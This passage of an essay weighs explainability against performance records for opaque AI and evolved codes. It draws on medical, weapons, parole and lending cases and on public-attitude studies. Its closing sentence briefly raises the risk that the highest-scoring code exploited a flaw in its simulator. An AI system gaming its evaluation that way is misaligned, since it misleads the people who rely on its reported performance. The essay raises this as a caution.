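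In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a 1990s project in which a neural network predicted deaths among pneumonia patients more accurately than the alternatives. The researchers decided not to use it after a separate program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. The network had probably learned the same pattern. If so, a hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

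London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. This is true, but someone had to notice the difference, and the researchers did so because they could read a rule.

An invented example shows how much unfamiliar conditions can matter. Suppose that, per million decisions, an opaque code causes 10 deaths in familiar conditions and 60 in unfamiliar ones, while a readable code causes 12 and 30. If a share q of decisions takes place in unfamiliar conditions, the readable code is safer when

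$$30q > 2(1-q), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

The readable code is therefore the better choice if more than about 6% of decisions fall outside the tested conditions. A performance record supplies only the 10 and the 12. Readable codes don't always work better when conditions change, but the short equations for industrial plants did, and people can at least examine a readable rule for situations where it would go wrong.

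A performance record is more useful if the machine's task is narrow. Howard compares Brimstone, a British missile that can choose its own target within a set area, with a robot guarding a checkpoint. The missile has to tell tanks from passenger vehicles, and testers can check that fairly thoroughly. The robot would have to tell a nervous driver from an attacker, and no set of tests could cover all the ways people behave at a checkpoint.

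### Repairing a machine

Durán lists the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as a failure of testing and error handling. The case also shows how hard it is to repair a machine without knowing what went wrong. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the manufacturer couldn't reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch was responsible, modified the machine, and announced that its safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but more patients received overdoses after that.

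A clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 people with its Therac-25 before the machine gave two patients fatal overdoses in 1986. Even 500 faultless treatments would have ruled out only failure rates above about 0.6%. Clinic staff then discovered that the fault appeared when an operator corrected the settings on the screen very quickly.

With a genetic algorithm, engineers can also repair the code without understanding the fault, by adding the failed case to the trials and continuing the evolution until the code handles it. But they can't easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only fitted the code to one example, and they have to build a new performance record for the new code. An engineer who knows that fast typing causes the overdose can also check whether other quick sequences do the same.

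Perhaps only a few people need this kind of understanding. The philosopher Wood argued in 2024 that explainability in military AI is valuable mainly to designers and troubleshooters, and much less to the soldiers who use it. It may even give soldiers too much confidence in a system. That is a good reason not to expect every operator to understand an evolved code, but someone still has to understand it well enough to fix it.

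### Who is responsible?

A manufacturer can agree in advance to compensate everyone its machine injures, whatever the cause. The machine's performance record is then enough to set the price, and nobody has to explain individual accidents.

Blame, unlike compensation, usually depends on what somebody could have foreseen. The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law, describes work by Kwik and van Engers (2021) on how hard it is to hold people legally accountable for outcomes they could not reasonably have expected, which is a problem when a weapon relies on unexplainable AI. A weapon's past performance does give some foresight. If it hits the wrong target in one attack out of 200, a commander who orders 200 attacks should know there is a 63% chance of at least one such error. But the commander still doesn't know which attack will go wrong, and so can't call it off.

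The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) treats this gap as a moral problem. The person who activates an autonomous weapon gives it a target description, an area and a period of time, but doesn't know exactly what it will attack, where or when. This loosens the link between what the person intended and what the weapon does. The ICRC sees predictability as one way to strengthen that link. It concludes that a weapon that keeps changing how it functions could hardly ever pass a legal review, because the earlier tests would no longer apply to it.

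The British organisation Article 36 wants the law to require "explicability", meaning that people can understand how a weapon works well enough to predict its effects and answer for them. Such a rule would ban some weapons and give weapon reviewers a criterion for assessing others. A speaker for the group said in a podcast that users wouldn't need to be programmers, but that systems whose effects are not predictable enough should be prohibited. An evolved code might meet this standard in a narrow setting through testing alone.

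Opacity also gives people a way to avoid blame. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an official who can override an expert system but will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong, and so has a strong incentive to let the machine decide. A good performance record strengthens this incentive because it makes following the machine easier to defend.

### Contesting a decision

In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS had given him a high risk score. He compared his assessment with those of other prisoners and found that one of the answers on his form was wrong. He couldn't show how much difference it made, because the company that made COMPAS kept the formula secret.

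No overall accuracy figure could have settled Rodríguez's complaint, because a system can be right about 99 prisoners in 100 and wrong about the one who is complaining. But he didn't need to understand the formula either. The company could have corrected the answer and run the program again, and the same remedy would work for an evolved code of any complexity. He lacked access, which a company can grant even when nobody can interpret its system.

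Rerunning the program doesn't help someone who disputes the grounds of a decision. An applicant can't object to a bank considering childhood addresses without knowing that it does. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations of how decisions about them were made, because they need them to look after their interests, by improving their chances next time and holding decision-makers to account.

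The ICRC thinks that giving reasons helps establish moral responsibility and makes people feel that they have been treated justly. A targeting program may give the cause of an attack, that somebody matched the description of an enemy fighter, without giving a reason why killing that person was right in the circumstances.

This last objection applies equally to a readable program. Even if the program consisted of three clear rules, the person would still have died for matching a description. Neither a good performance record nor an explanation of the code can resolve this, since those who accept the objection want a human being to make the decision.

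### Checking whose values are inside

Calling performance "better" involves a moral judgment. Suppose human drivers kill 50 people a year in each of a city's two districts, and the automated cars that replace them kill 55 in the first and 5 in the second. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, but residents of the first district are worse off. Somebody who thinks to break the performance record down by district can discover this, just as sorting the bank's applicants by race revealed discrimination.

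Inspectors of evolved codes can also examine the fitness function, which people can often read even when the finished code is incomprehensible. Publishing it would let outsiders object before the search starts.

Inspecting the fitness function wouldn't catch everything. A fitness function for loan decisions that rewarded only repayment would look neutral, but the evolved code could still use applicants' addresses to predict repayment. Inspectors would need to examine the fitness function to learn what the designers wanted, and test the finished code to learn how it pursues that goal.

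### What people choose when they can't have both

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 article by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, reports seven studies of this trade-off with 2,475 members of the public. Participants wanted AI systems to be interpretable across many uses, and they cared more about interpretability when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. When more interpretability meant less accuracy, however, they prioritized accuracy, even in high-stakes situations.

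Sabine van der Veer and colleagues found a more divided response in 2021 from two British citizens' juries of 18 members each, which spent five days hearing evidence and discussing four uses of AI. The juries favoured accuracy over explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy.

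The juries probably made this distinction because almost everyone agrees on what a good result is in medicine, while people often disagree about who deserves a job or a second chance. If so, the public would accept an unexplained code more readily for braking than for choosing between two potential victims of a crash. Weapons may be a separate case. The ICRC reports that opinion polls up to 2018 generally showed opposition to autonomous weapons, and that people objected to them more strongly than to remote-controlled ones.

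These preferences are evidence of what people would accept, but they don't show that accepting it would be wise. Participants in such studies usually learn how accurate each system is and take the figure as given. Someone choosing between an evolved code and a readable one has to decide whether to believe the figure, and the code with the highest score may be the one most likely to have exploited a flaw in its simulator.
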